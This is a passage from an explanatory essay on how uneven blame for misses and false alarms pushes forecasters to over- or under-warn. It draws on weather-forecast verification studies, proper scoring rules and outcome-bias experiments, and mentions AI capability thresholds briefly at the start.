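# How uneven blame makes institutions warn too much or too little

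## How does uneven blame change what a forecaster says?

Forecasters who warn of harm can make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful event that happened without a warning, and a *false alarm* is a warning that no harmful event followed. Weather services and intelligence agencies make both errors, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) can too. An AI company may set a *capability threshold* in advance, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards, and it then has to judge whether a new model has reached that level.

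*Asymmetric blame* means that a forecaster faces a greater penalty for one kind of error than for the other. The penalty may be a lawsuit, a lost job or ridicule, and a "forecaster" is anyone who issues a warning or holds one back. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where forecasters can check their work against the weather within days. The theory assumes that forecasters try to keep their expected penalties low. It therefore shows which way blame pushes them, but separate evidence is needed to show that real people yield to that pressure.

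### The warning threshold

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) puts modern prices on Aesop's fable. When the shepherd boy cries wolf, six villagers run up the hill and each loses an hour's work worth $10, so a shout costs the village $60 whether or not there is a wolf. If a wolf comes and nobody runs, the village loses three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The expected cost of silence is therefore $600 multiplied by the chance of a wolf. The two costs are equal when that chance is 10%, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks it is higher.

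A slightly different bookkeeping gives a formula that is easier to carry over to other cases. Even a village with perfect foresight would spend $60 on a day when the wolf came, so the avoidable cost of a miss is $540, against $60 for a false alarm. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, make this conversion for weather warnings. Write F for the cost of a false alarm, M for the cost of a miss and p for the probability of harm. A warning then costs (1 − p)F on average and silence costs pM. The warning is cheaper when

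p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the *warning threshold*, the probability of harm above which the forecaster issues a warning. For the village it is 60/600, the same 10% as before. The threshold depends only on the *harm ratio*, which is how many times as much a miss harms the public as a false alarm does. The village's harm ratio is 9, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 9).

The calculation assumes that the villagers save every sheep if they run. If they saved only half, a shout would prevent $300 of damage instead of $600, and the threshold would double to 20%.

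### When the forecaster's costs are not the public's

The boy does not own the sheep. Suppose the villagers scold him for a false alarm and dismiss him for a miss, and he considers one dismissal as bad as 49 scoldings. His *blame ratio*, how many times heavier his penalty is for a miss than for a false alarm, is then 49. He uses the same formula as the village, but with his own penalties.

| Whose costs | False alarm | Miss | Warn from |
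|---|---|---|---|
| The village | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A boy who fears dismissal after a miss | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| A boy who faces equal blame for both errors | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The boy's interests conflict with the village's when the chance of a wolf is between 2% and 10%. Suppose he puts the chance at 5% on a hundred occasions, and a wolf comes on about five of them. If he shouts every time, the village suffers 95 false alarms. If he never shouts, it suffers five misses, each as bad as nine false alarms, for a total of 45, so it would prefer silence. But the boy would get 95 scoldings for shouting and five dismissals for staying silent. Five dismissals are as bad for him as 245 scoldings, so he shouts. This is *over-warning*, which means issuing a warning at a lower probability than the public's losses justify, or stating a higher probability than one believes.

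When the boy is blamed equally for missed wolves and false alarms, he warns too little. At a 30% chance of a wolf, the village loses 270 over a hundred silences and 70 over a hundred shouts, but the boy expects 30 penalties for silence and 70 for shouting. He therefore keeps quiet, as he does whenever the chance is between 10% and 50%. *Under-warning* means staying silent at a probability that justifies a warning, or stating a lower probability than one believes. It can also mean warning late. When evidence builds up gradually, a forecaster who waits for 50% warns later than the public would have wished.

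A 50% rule performs badly for rare dangers, though it sounds neutral. In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) simulated 10 million earthquakes across California and an alarm system that had perfect data on each earthquake's size and position. The system alerted a user when very strong shaking, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity, was more likely than not. Excluding cases where the system correctly sent no alert, 63% of outcomes were missed alerts and 25% were correct alerts. Misses were common because small and distant earthquakes vastly outnumber large near ones, and a tiny fraction of them shake a site much harder than expected. Alerting at far weaker expected shaking produced many false alarms but gave the best overall results for users willing to tolerate them.

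Uneven blame therefore does harm only when the blame ratio differs from the harm ratio. A boy with a blame ratio of 9 would serve this village perfectly, because the two ratios would match. Evidence that people punish misses more than false alarms is not enough to show over-warning, because the public may also suffer more from misses. Showing it also requires the harm ratio, which is often missing. Taggart and colleagues note that meteorological agencies have long chosen the wind speeds or rainfall that count as dangerous, but have less often specified how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Credit for a correct warning also lowers the threshold for warning, just as extra blame for a miss does, because a forecaster who stays silent gives up that credit.

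Official performance targets can create the same gap even without public anger. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology sets yearly regional targets for its fire weather warnings. Forecasters should warn of at least 70% of events, and at most 40% of warnings should be false. Taggart and colleagues worked out what a forecaster who cared only about the targets would do. Under idealised assumptions, she would start the year by warning whenever the chance of an event was roughly 30% or higher. If, near the end of the year, she had safely met the first target but risked missing the second, she would do best to warn only when an event was nearly certain. Residents facing the same danger would then get a warning in the first month but not in the last.

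Other measures encourage forecasters to warn more readily. A forecaster gets the best result on the Gerrity score, a common measure, by warning whenever the probability exceeds the event's usual frequency. For an event that occurs in fewer than one in a hundred cases, that threshold can be 1%. These are deductions about forecasters who try to maximise a score, and Taggart and colleagues do not claim to have found any who do.

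### How a stated probability bends

A forecaster could avoid using a threshold by announcing a probability and leaving the decision to others. Roulston and Smith recommend this, arguing that every yes-or-no warning contains a guess about what its users stand to lose. But someone still has to judge how good the probabilities are. One test is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on 20% of the days when the forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain. Another test is a score that gives each forecast a penalty and averages the penalties over many days.

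Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the best-known of these scores while working at the US Weather Bureau. His complaint was that forecasters were "playing the system". It was often easier, he wrote, to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a score that would influence the forecaster "in no undesirable way", and he chose squared error. In the modern form, which Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, set out, the penalty is (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles the number and changes nothing else.)

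Suppose the forecaster believes the chance of rain is p. Her expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

She cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. If she believes the probability is 5%, reporting 5% gives her an average penalty of 0.0475, while reporting 20% gives her one of 0.070. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, value such scores because they encourage careful and honest forecasts.

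A small change to the penalty can remove this property. If the penalty were the distance between r and x, without the square, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.05 + 0.9r, which is lowest when she reports zero. This rule treats rainy and dry days alike, but it still gives her a reason to deny a risk she believes exists.

Blame that depends on the outcome bends the report as well. Say that errors on rainy days count five times, because people complain about a soaking and forget an umbrella they carried for nothing. The forecaster now wants to make 5p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² as small as possible, and the best report is

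r = 5p / (5p + 1 − p).

A belief of 5% becomes a report of about 21%. Under the weighted penalty the honest 5% would cost her 0.228 and the inflated figure costs 0.198, so honesty has become the more expensive choice. In betting terms she multiplies the odds of rain by five. A true 1% turns into about 5% and a true 20% into 56%, while complete certainty in either direction stays where it was. Meteorologists call the resulting pattern *wet bias*, which means stating a higher chance of rain than the record bears out. (Finding the pattern in real rain forecasts would not by itself show that blame had caused it.)

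Inflating a probability has much the same practical effect as lowering a threshold. A farmer who takes the forecast at face value and acts at a stated 10% would be acting when the forecaster believed the probability was only 2.2%. That is close to the threshold used by the boy who feared dismissal.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result behind the example. Multiplying a proper score by any weight that varies with the outcome shifts the forecaster's best report towards the outcomes with more weight. In the extreme case, the audience looks back at forecasts only after disasters. Errors on quiet days then carry no weight, so the best report is always a 100% chance of disaster.

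Their simulation shows how badly such an audience can misjudge skill. An honest forecaster knew everything knowable in advance about a partly random quantity. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but added a large constant to every forecast. Over all cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the honest forecaster. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's average error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35. This reversal disappears when events are highly predictable, so the risk of misjudging skill is greatest in fields where nobody can forecast well.

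*Outcome bias* is a different mistake: judging a single decision by how things turned out instead of by what was known at the time. A boy who stayed silent when the chance of a wolf was 1% chose correctly for this village, even if the wolf then came.

A service can emphasise misses without distorting forecasts if it fixes the emphasis in advance and matches the score to the decision. Taggart and colleagues propose a score that penalises misses and false alarms in proportion to the harm each does, so a forecaster scores best by warning at the public's own threshold. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) describes a score with the same property for services that set their warning levels from a grid of likelihood and severity.

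### Why many false alarms do not prove bias

A low warning threshold produces false alarms even when nobody distorts the forecast. If the chance of a wolf is exactly 10% each time the shepherd boy shouts, then on average nine of every ten shouts bring the villagers out for nothing. Roulston and Smith point out that a false alarm rate as high as 90% could be rational for this village.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same calculation to the body's defences. If running from a suspicious noise burns 100 calories and a lion's attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of these responses will be false alarms, and that this is normal. That figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. Louder and clearer noises are more likely to be a lion, so the overall share of false alarms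 is lower.

The share of warnings that turn out to be false alarms also depends on how the forecaster's probabilities are spread. If they fall evenly between 0 and 100%, Roulston and Smith's formula gives a share of (1 − threshold)/2, or 45% for a threshold of 10%. For rare events, most of the probabilities are low, and the share at the same threshold rises towards 90%. The number of false alarms therefore reflects the forecaster's skill and the rarity of the event as well as her threshold. Better evidence of over-warning would include stated probabilities that run above the observed frequencies, or warnings issued at probabilities too low to justify the precautions the public would take.

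Those costs can be hard to estimate, because comparing one miss with one false alarm ignores the risk that people may stop listening. Roulston and Smith modelled a public that becomes less willing to act as false alarms multiply. In their simplest version, the share of people who obey equals the warning threshold, so if a service warns once the probability reaches 30%, 30% of people obey. When acting costs little compared with the loss, the best threshold is then about 58%. This is far above what costs alone would suggest and close to the 60% that the UK Met Office used for its early warnings of severe weather. The 58% figure is not a reliable guide, because Roulston and Smith chose that link between threshold and obedience for its simplicity and call the real one poorly understood. In their fuller model, raising the threshold saves less than 5% when likely events are rare and the public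 is very impatient.

Fear of catastrophic losses, by contrast, is a reason to warn more often. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considered a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty and costs ten times as much as protection against it. A user who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on 8% of the harmless days, or roughly two a month. With the same forecasting system, a user who wants to limit the monthly loss exceeded only one month in a hundred should accept them on 23%, or nearly seven a month. Two honest services could therefore warn at very different rates because one worries about an inattentive public and the other about a catastrophic month.

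### Hedging

Over-warning and under-warning both leave a record that someone can check. A forecaster who would rather not leave one may resort to *hedging*, which means wording a judgement so that no outcome can show it to be wrong. For example, "there could be wolves about this season" is neither a miss if a wolf comes nor a false alarm if none does. Jolliffe and Stephenson, like other specialists in checking forecasts, instead use "hedging" to mean reporting any probability other than the one the forecaster believes. That is over-warning or under-warning, and a long enough record can expose it.

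If we add to the threshold model a vague statement that escapes both penalties and only irritates the audience somewhat, vagueness should be most tempting at the forecaster's threshold, where neither clear statement is safe. When she is nearly sure, one of them is safe and she gains little by being vague. The boy with a blame ratio of 49, for example, expects 0.98 of a scolding at a 2% chance of a wolf, whether he shouts or keeps quiet. At any other probability, the better of those two choices would bring him less expected blame.

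If both penalties were ten times heavier, his threshold would stay at 2%, because their ratio is unchanged, but a clear answer would now bring him a penalty of 9.8 scoldings, while the penalty for a vague one would stay the same. On this reasoning, the ratio of the penalties determines whether a forecaster leans towards alarm or silence, and their size determines how much she gains by being vague. The temptation to be vague is an inference from the model, and it depends on the audience accepting vague answers. Intelligence analysts use *estimative language*, words such as "likely" or "serious possibility" that express a probability without a number, and two readers may take the same phrase to mean different odds.

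## Do weather forecasters overstate the chance of rain, and is blame the reason?

Daily rain forecasts are a convenient test of the theory. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the American statistician Nate Silver popularised the idea that commercial forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain to avoid angry viewers. The Weather Channel, a large commercial forecaster, did overstate low chances of rain in the mid-2000s. But a later and much bigger study found that forecasts understated the chance of rain more often than they overstated it, and there is little evidence that blame caused the overstatements.

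### The Weather Channel in 2004–2006

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) recorded forecasts every day for 14 months from the popular website of The Weather Channel, a US cable network. They chose one city in each state, then excluded eight that were more than 20 km from the nearest weather station, which left 42 locations and about 169,000 forecasts. Each forecast gave the chance of rain between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on the same day or a day up to nine days ahead.

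They then sorted the forecasts by stated probability and counted how often it rained. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will be slightly off through luck, so Bickel and Kim allowed a margin that such a forecaster would stay within 99% of the time. The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions. By their formula, rain on anything from about 18.5% to 21.5% of those occasions would have passed. It rained on 5.5%, or roughly 270 times instead of nearly 1,000. (The margin is somewhat too narrow, because one storm can soak several cities, but no reasonable correction would stretch it that far.)

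Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% passed the test, and users could take them at face value. Forecasts of 30% or lower failed, as did forecasts of 100%, though a single exception is enough to fail a forecast of 0% or 100%. Four out of five same-day forecasts were 30% or lower, so most of the forecasts the public saw were in the ranges that failed.

On average, the same-day forecasts gave a 23.2% chance of rain, and it rained 18.0% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the method, because Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts in the late morning, Central time, and counted only the rain that fell afterwards. If the published figure still described the whole day, it would look too high. Next-day forecasts do not have this problem, but they were still too high by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for same-day forecasts.

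The bias was worse from April to September, when same-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by an average of 8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 in the cooler half of the year. In the warm months, the overstatement affected every forecast below a 50% chance of rain. The company predicted more rain in those months even though it rained slightly less often.

The Weather Channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. Eight days ahead, it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and 50% only 95 times. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, report that the company did this deliberately because it thought people would read 50% as a lack of knowledge. They object that 50% is a strong statement, since it is more than twice the usual frequency of rain.

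### A larger comparison

That later study covered almost 13 million forecasts for 734 weather stations between November 2008 and October 2010. It compared The Weather Channel with the National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's forecaster, and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses. The table shows the average stated chance of rain minus how often it rained, in percentage points. A positive number means the forecasts overstated the chance of rain.

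| Days ahead and season | NWS | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, cool | −1.7 | +3.2 | −3.0 |
| 1 day, warm | −3.0 | +0.6 | −6.4 |
| 3 days, cool | −5.0 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| 3 days, warm | −6.0 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| 7 days, cool | not studied | −5.0 | −2.1 |
| 7 days, warm | not studied | −4.3 | −4.2 |
| 8 days, cool | not studied | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| 8 days, warm | not studied | +2.8 | −3.9 |

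The NWS understated the chance of rain at all three lead times in the study, and CustomWeather did so at all fourteen of its lead times. The Weather Channel overstated it one, eight and nine days ahead, but understated it three to seven days ahead.

The NWS's forecasts look too dry partly because of how its website worked. The site left a 0% chance blank, and usually a 10% chance too. Bickel and colleagues counted blanks as 0%, which lowered the average whenever a blank stood for 10%. An earlier conference version by Bickel, Floehr and Kim shows how much missing figures can distort the result. In that version, the NWS's forecasts for four days ahead averaged 9.7%, but it rained 22.8% of the time. The journal article dropped these forecasts because the NWS so often failed to post them. Blanks don't explain all of the dry bias, though, because the NWS's next-day forecasts of 40% to 80% were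 also too low. Adding five percentage points to them would have improved their calibration.

The Weather Channel also understated some high chances of rain. When it gave a next-day chance of 70%, it rained 84% of the time. The journal article leaves out same-day forecasts, but a conference abstract with the same title, *Comparing NWS POP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, reports that the company still overstated same-day chances below 30%. Excessive caution about extreme numbers could produce both errors, but fear of blame for missed rain would not lower a 70% forecast.

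The seasonal pattern had also changed. In 2004–2006 The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts were 6.4 points too high in the warm months and 1.4 points too high in the cool ones. By 2008–2010 they were 0.6 points too high in the warm months and 3.2 in the cool ones. Viewers are unlikely to have stopped minding unexpected rain between the two periods, so a change in the company's methods or the different set of locations is a more likely reason.

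These measurements end in October 2010, so they are a poor guide to today's forecasts. ForecastWatch's *Best Sellers* (2019) describes forecasts from The Weather Channel and AccuWeather, another commercial forecaster, as too wet and those from the NWS as closer to the actual rainfall. But it repeats what Eric Floehr, who evaluates forecasts, told Silver for the 2012 book. Floehr also co-authored the 2011 study, whose results are less clear-cut.

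### Local television

When local stations gave a 100% chance of rain, it rained about 68% of the time, according to Silver's figures as summarized in Graph Paper Diaries' *the signal and the noise chapter 4* (2016). The figure was 92% for The Weather Channel and 98% for the NWS.

The local result comes from a school assignment. Stefanie Eggleston, a fifth-grader in north-west Missouri, had to monitor the weather at home for a week, and her father, who liked statistics, helped her expand the project. The World's *bad weather* (2013) recounts that they recorded the 10 p.m. newscast on every local network for seven months and also tracked the NWS forecasts.

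This is a small sample from one television market. Seven months contain about 210 evenings, and the stations can have forecast certain rain on only some of them. A failed 100% forecast may also reflect overconfidence rather than wet bias. An overconfident forecaster would also be wrong too often when forecasting no rain, so the stations' record on 0% forecasts matters just as much.

Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997), in *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, did check such days, in Oklahoma City. Two local media outlets published percentages for up to seven days ahead, and the comparison covered 321 days in 1994 and 1995. When either outlet gave a 0% chance, it rained about 12% of the time. Both were too dry overall, and increasingly so at longer range. Seven days ahead, one outlet's 0% forecasts preceded rain slightly more often than its 20% forecasts did. Brooks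 and colleagues could not score the rain forecasts of the other local media, which used cloud pictures or phrases such as "kind of crummy". (Whatever the intention, such wording has the same effect as hedging.)

One small study suggests that local television forecasters exaggerate the chance of rain, and another found the reverse. Neither supports a general claim about local forecasters.

### Was blame the cause?

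The best evidence for blame is an admission by Bruce Rose, a former vice president of The Weather Channel, who told Silver that if its forecasts had "zero bias in precipitation", then "we'd probably be in trouble". *tut tut tut looks like rain* (Sharp, 2012) reproduces the passage. In another extract, on the economics website Econlib, Silver calls the bias deliberate and attributes it to the company's economic incentives. He argues that people curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus.

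Rose was well placed to know, so his remark deserves weight, but it is unclear from it what trouble he meant. It might have been complaints or viewers switching to a competitor. Rose had also helped Bickel and Kim understand how the company made its forecasts, and what he told them suggests a more technical explanation.

The company's meteorologists started with figures from a computer and adjusted the chance of rain indirectly, by changing the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so Bickel and Kim suspect that the software treated all dry probabilities, such as 5% and 20%, as nearly the same. This would explain why the errors clustered at the bottom of the scale. It does not fully explain why the forecasts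 overstated the chance of rain, since careless treatment of low numbers could just as easily make them too dry. The meteorologists may still have been adding thunder to their descriptions too often.

Blame also doesn't easily explain the errors in forecasts made with little human editing. Meteorologists at The Weather Channel rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead. Yet in 2004–2006 the eight-day forecasts overstated the chance of rain by 5.2 percentage points, exactly as much as the same-day ones, and by 9.1 points in the warm months. Managers could have set the computer to overstate the chance of rain on purpose, but then the seven-day forecasts should have overstated it too, and they understated it by 1.5 points.

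The pattern of errors also doesn't fit a simple blame explanation. In the weighted-score example, a forecaster who fears missed rain multiplies the odds of rain by a fixed number. Turning 5.5% into 20% requires multiplying the odds by about 4.3. If The Weather Channel had done this across the whole scale, it would have rained on only about 19% of the days when it announced a 50% chance. But its same-day forecasts of 50% were well calibrated. Blame could still explain the pattern if viewers complain only when rain follows a forecast they took as dry. That is plausible, but it is an extra assumption that nobody in these studies tested.

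Rounding to the nearest ten explains little, because it would turn 5.5% into 10%, not 20%. The company also used the highest hourly chance of rain as the figure for the whole 12-hour window. If anything, that would have made forecasts too dry, because the chance of rain at some point in 12 hours is at least as high as in any single hour. Avoiding 50% did push some forecasts up to 60%. The motive was fear of looking ignorant, which is a kind of blame but is unrelated to misses drawing more blame than false alarms.

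Forecasters may also exaggerate to attract an audience. *Is Your Weatherman Off the Mark?*, a trade article from NextTV, estimates that news brings in 35–40% of a typical station's revenue and that weather accounts for about 30% of that, or more than a tenth of the total. It also reports that long-range forecasts and breathless trailers for extreme weather draw viewers well. A station seeking viewers might overstate a storm even if nobody ever complained about a missed one.

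Some readers of Silver think public and commercial forecasts differ because the forecasters answer to different people. Graph Paper Diaries, for instance, points out that the NWS is taxpayer-funded and may have to defend its record before Congress. But CustomWeather's figures show that selling forecasts does not in itself make a company overstate the chance of rain.

### How to tell the explanations apart

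Researchers could use the company's own logs to find where the bias entered, by comparing the computer's original probability with the published one and checking how each edit changed it. They could also ask meteorologists for a private estimate before each broadcast and reward them by Brier score, which gives them no reason to misstate what they believe. If the private estimates were well calibrated and the published ones were not, the forecasters' own judgement would not be the source of the bias. In that case, if the bias disappeared when the company replaced its software, the old program probably caused it.

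Each explanation for the bias implies a different pattern in the forecasts. If viewers' anger over spoiled plans drives the bias, it should be larger on summer Saturdays than on summer Tuesdays, whereas any bias from the editing software should be the same on both days. If stations are chasing ratings, we would expect them to exaggerate storms and snow more than drizzle, especially in the weeks when their audiences are being counted. In a farming district during a drought, the bias might even reverse, because a false promise of rain could annoy people more than a surprise shower.

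### Do severe impacts raise the stated likelihood?

In 2024, British psychologists and partners from four Southeast Asian weather organisations published experiments testing whether forecasters choose a higher likelihood category for the same odds when the possible damage is worse. Weather records cannot show this because they don't include what a forecaster would have said if less had been at stake. The pilot study had 150 participants in Indonesia and the Philippines, and the main study had 213 in those two countries, Malaysia and Vietnam. The researchers recruited participants through the national weather services and an Indonesian meteorological college.

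Participants used a warning grid from the World Meteorological Organization. Its columns run from minimal to severe impact and its rows from very low to high likelihood. Participants might read, for example, that a particular kind of damage had a 10–30% chance of happening, then click the cell for the warning they would issue. Because the columns already accounted for severity, the choice of row should have depended only on the stated chance.

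In the main study, participants on average put severe impacts in a higher likelihood row than minor impacts with the same stated chance. The effect was sizeable, with severity accounting for 17% of the variation that remained after allowing for the other factors in the analysis. But it appeared only in Indonesia and Vietnam, whereas the pilot had found it in the Philippines and not in Indonesia. The researchers tentatively suggest that the Malaysian and Filipino participants did not show the effect because they were not working in their first language. That does not fit the pilot, in which the Filipino participants also worked in English. It may matter more that the main study's recruitment email in the Philippines mistakenly disclosed the research questions.

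The researchers also found that, in every country, participants who chose a more severe column tended to choose a higher likelihood row. This is weaker evidence, because participants made both choices with a single click, and people who tend to mark everything high would produce the same link.

Readers may inflate a warning again. When the same participants translated finished warnings into percentages, they gave higher figures for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood row. In this task, severity accounted for 35% of the remaining variation.

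Few participants defended the practice. The researchers described a severe but unlikely impact and offered two warnings, one of which raised the likelihood. Between 17% and 19% of participants in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines chose the raised version, as did 32% in Vietnam. How often participants said they would raise the likelihood did not predict how much they had raised it earlier. Professionals may therefore overstate a likelihood without intending to, whereas Silver described a deliberate policy.

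The experiments did not vary blame, and nobody faced a penalty for a wrong answer. The more severe a flood is, the worse a miss is for both the public and the forecaster, so concern for either could raise the stated likelihood. Participants may also have judged the odds relative to how common such events are, since a 40% chance is high for a rare disaster and low for a common nuisance. The researchers add that forecasters might understate the likelihood to avoid issuing a red alert, the most serious warning, because it is so costly and disruptive. A future experiment could isolate blame by telling some participants to expect criticism for misses and others to expect it for false alarms, while keeping the flood and its probability the same.

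## Are misses really blamed more than false alarms?

Anyone who attributes a bad warning to fear of blame assumes that people punish misses more than false alarms, but few researchers have tested this. The most direct test found only a mild difference, and a large study of US elections found that voters withheld credit for prevention rather than punishing officials for disasters. In two well-known American cases, officials were blamed for false alarms.

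### How people grade wrong forecasts

In *Which forecast errors matter most?*, Sauter and Wapler (2026) surveyed visitors at two open days of the German weather service, in Offenbach in September 2024 and in Hamburg in June 2025. Visitors read short stories on posters in which they planned an outing, saw a forecast and then got different weather. They graded each forecast by ballot on the German school scale, from 1 (excellent) to 6 (insufficient). Each survey used six stories, four of which appeared in both.

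In half of the eight stories, the reader cancelled the outing and the weather turned out better than forecast. In the other half, the reader went ahead and the weather turned out worse. Sauter and Wapler treat the first group as false alarms and the second as misses, which is a looser sense of "miss" than a harmful event without any warning. The misses received an average grade of 3.85 and the false alarms 3.36, a gap of about half a grade.

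| What the forecast got wrong | False alarm | Miss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3.17 | 3.69 | 0.52 |
| Timing | 3.19 | 3.28 | 0.09 |
| Intensity | 3.63 | 4.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 3.46 | 4.35 | 0.89 |

Visitors were harshest about a forecast of on-and-off rain when the rain turned out to be continuous. Timing made almost no difference, perhaps because the hail in that story began just as the reader got back to the car. Sauter and Wapler suspect that some visitors did not see this as a miss.

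People who visit a weather service on a Saturday are not a random sample, and nobody recorded how many took part. The visitors cast 1,424 votes, 965 in Offenbach and 459 in Hamburg. (The article gives 615 for Hamburg, but its counts for the separate stories add up to 459, which fits the total.) Grades for the same location story differed by as much as 0.34 between the two cities, so a gap of half a grade is not far above the noise, though all four pairs differ in the same direction.

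A harder problem is that the harm in the stories was not equal. A soaking may be worse than a lost afternoon, so visitors may have been grading the damage as well as the forecaster. The gap is also small. If a grade of 1 means no blame, misses drew 2.85 points of blame and false alarms 2.36, a blame ratio of 1.2. A forecaster facing that ratio would warn only when the chance of harm exceeded 45%. School grades don't really support this arithmetic, but in the shepherd boy's village a blame ratio of 1.2 would lead to under-warning, even though misses drew more blame.

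### Judging a decision by its result

The German stories gave no information about how good the forecast had been at the time, so visitors could reasonably treat a bad result as evidence of a bad forecast. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, removed that justification by giving people all the information the decision-maker had, including the odds, and varying only the outcome.

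In one case, a heart condition has forced a 55-year-old man to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it, and his doctor decides to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the doctor's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the decision and the odds were the same.

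Each student rated both versions at different points in the questionnaire, and many said they remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but as a group those seven had still rated the failures lower. The original sample was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) describes a preregistered replication with 692 online participants and a different design, which again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

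Another case is closer to a missed warning. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise the chance of cancer to only about 17%, too low to change the treatment, so the doctor correctly skips the test. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated this decision an average of −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer.

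They preferred a doctor who ordered the pointless X-ray. That doctor scored 11.2 even when the X-ray came back negative and the woman did have cancer, so ordering a useless test protected the doctor from criticism better than a good outcome did.

Baron and Hershey later reran the case, stressing that the doctor had no further information and using ratings only from participants who agreed that outcomes should not matter. The doctor who skipped the test was rated −11.0 if the woman had cancer and −10.5 if she did not, so the penalty for the miss almost vanished. But the doctor who ordered the useless test and missed the cancer still scored 13.4. In these small samples, the reward for visibly doing something held up better than the punishment for the miss.

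Outcome bias makes blame depend on luck, and it should increase blame most for whichever error has the worse visible result. It does not by itself make people blame misses more than false alarms, because a false alarm is a bad outcome too.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Outcome bias distorts how people judge a particular decision. People can also be misled by which forecasts they choose to review, even if they score each one fairly. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which someone asks whether the forecast had predicted the rush. If people ask only on such days, the forecasts will tend to look too low, even when they are well calibrated over the year.

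Lerch and colleagues call the resulting predicament the *forecaster's dilemma*, because an honest forecaster looks worse than one who always predicts disaster.

Scoring forecasts only on the days when disaster strikes favors alarmists, as an example with the Brier score shows. Suppose the chance of disaster is 5% on each of a hundred days, and disaster strikes on five of them. A forecaster who says 5% every day gets a penalty of 0.9025 on each disaster day and 0.0025 on each quiet day, for a total of 4.75. An alarmist who says 100% every day gets no penalty on the disaster days but a penalty of 1 on each of the 95 quiet days, for a total of 95. If we count only the disaster days, the first forecaster's total is 4.51 and the alarmist's is zero.

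The Brier score encourages honesty because exaggerating the risk adds more to a forecaster's total penalty on quiet days than it takes off on disastrous ones. A forecaster scored only on disastrous days would face no penalty for exaggerating.

In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the "extremist" beat the honest forecaster on the highest 5% of outcomes by adding 2.5 to every forecast. That was a huge exaggeration, since about two-thirds of outcomes fell between −1 and 1. Over all outcomes, the extremist did far worse than even a third forecaster, who knew nothing and always predicted the long-run average of zero. An exaggerator need not be as crude as this one.

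The ranking changes after a disaster because extreme outcomes usually involve luck that nobody could foresee. When the outcome is 2, the part that a forecaster could know in advance supplies, on average, only a third of the total. The honest forecaster announces only that part, about 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist always exaggerates by the same amount, and the resulting forecast of about 3.17 happens to be closer, at 1.17 too high.

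Asking forecasters for a full range of probabilities instead of a single number does not solve the problem. When Lerch and colleagues scored such forecasts only on the cases with the highest outcomes, the extremist forecaster still scored best.

Their remedy is to keep every case and build the emphasis on disasters into the score. The score measures how accurately each forecast gave the chance of crossing a danger line, whether or not the outcome crossed it. Scored this way, the honest forecaster came first again and the extremist came last by a wide margin. People who want to examine only some of the forecasts can also select them by what the forecaster said. For example, they could take every day with a stated chance of disaster above 70% and count how many disasters followed.

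The dilemma is mathematical, so it does not show how often real audiences ignore quiet days. Lerch and colleagues illustrate the habit with 16 headlines. Most concern events that did happen, such as the storm surge from Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and several celebrate people who had predicted the financial crisis. But they chose the headlines as examples and did not count how often the press also criticises forecasters for predicting disasters that did not happen.

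### What voters reward

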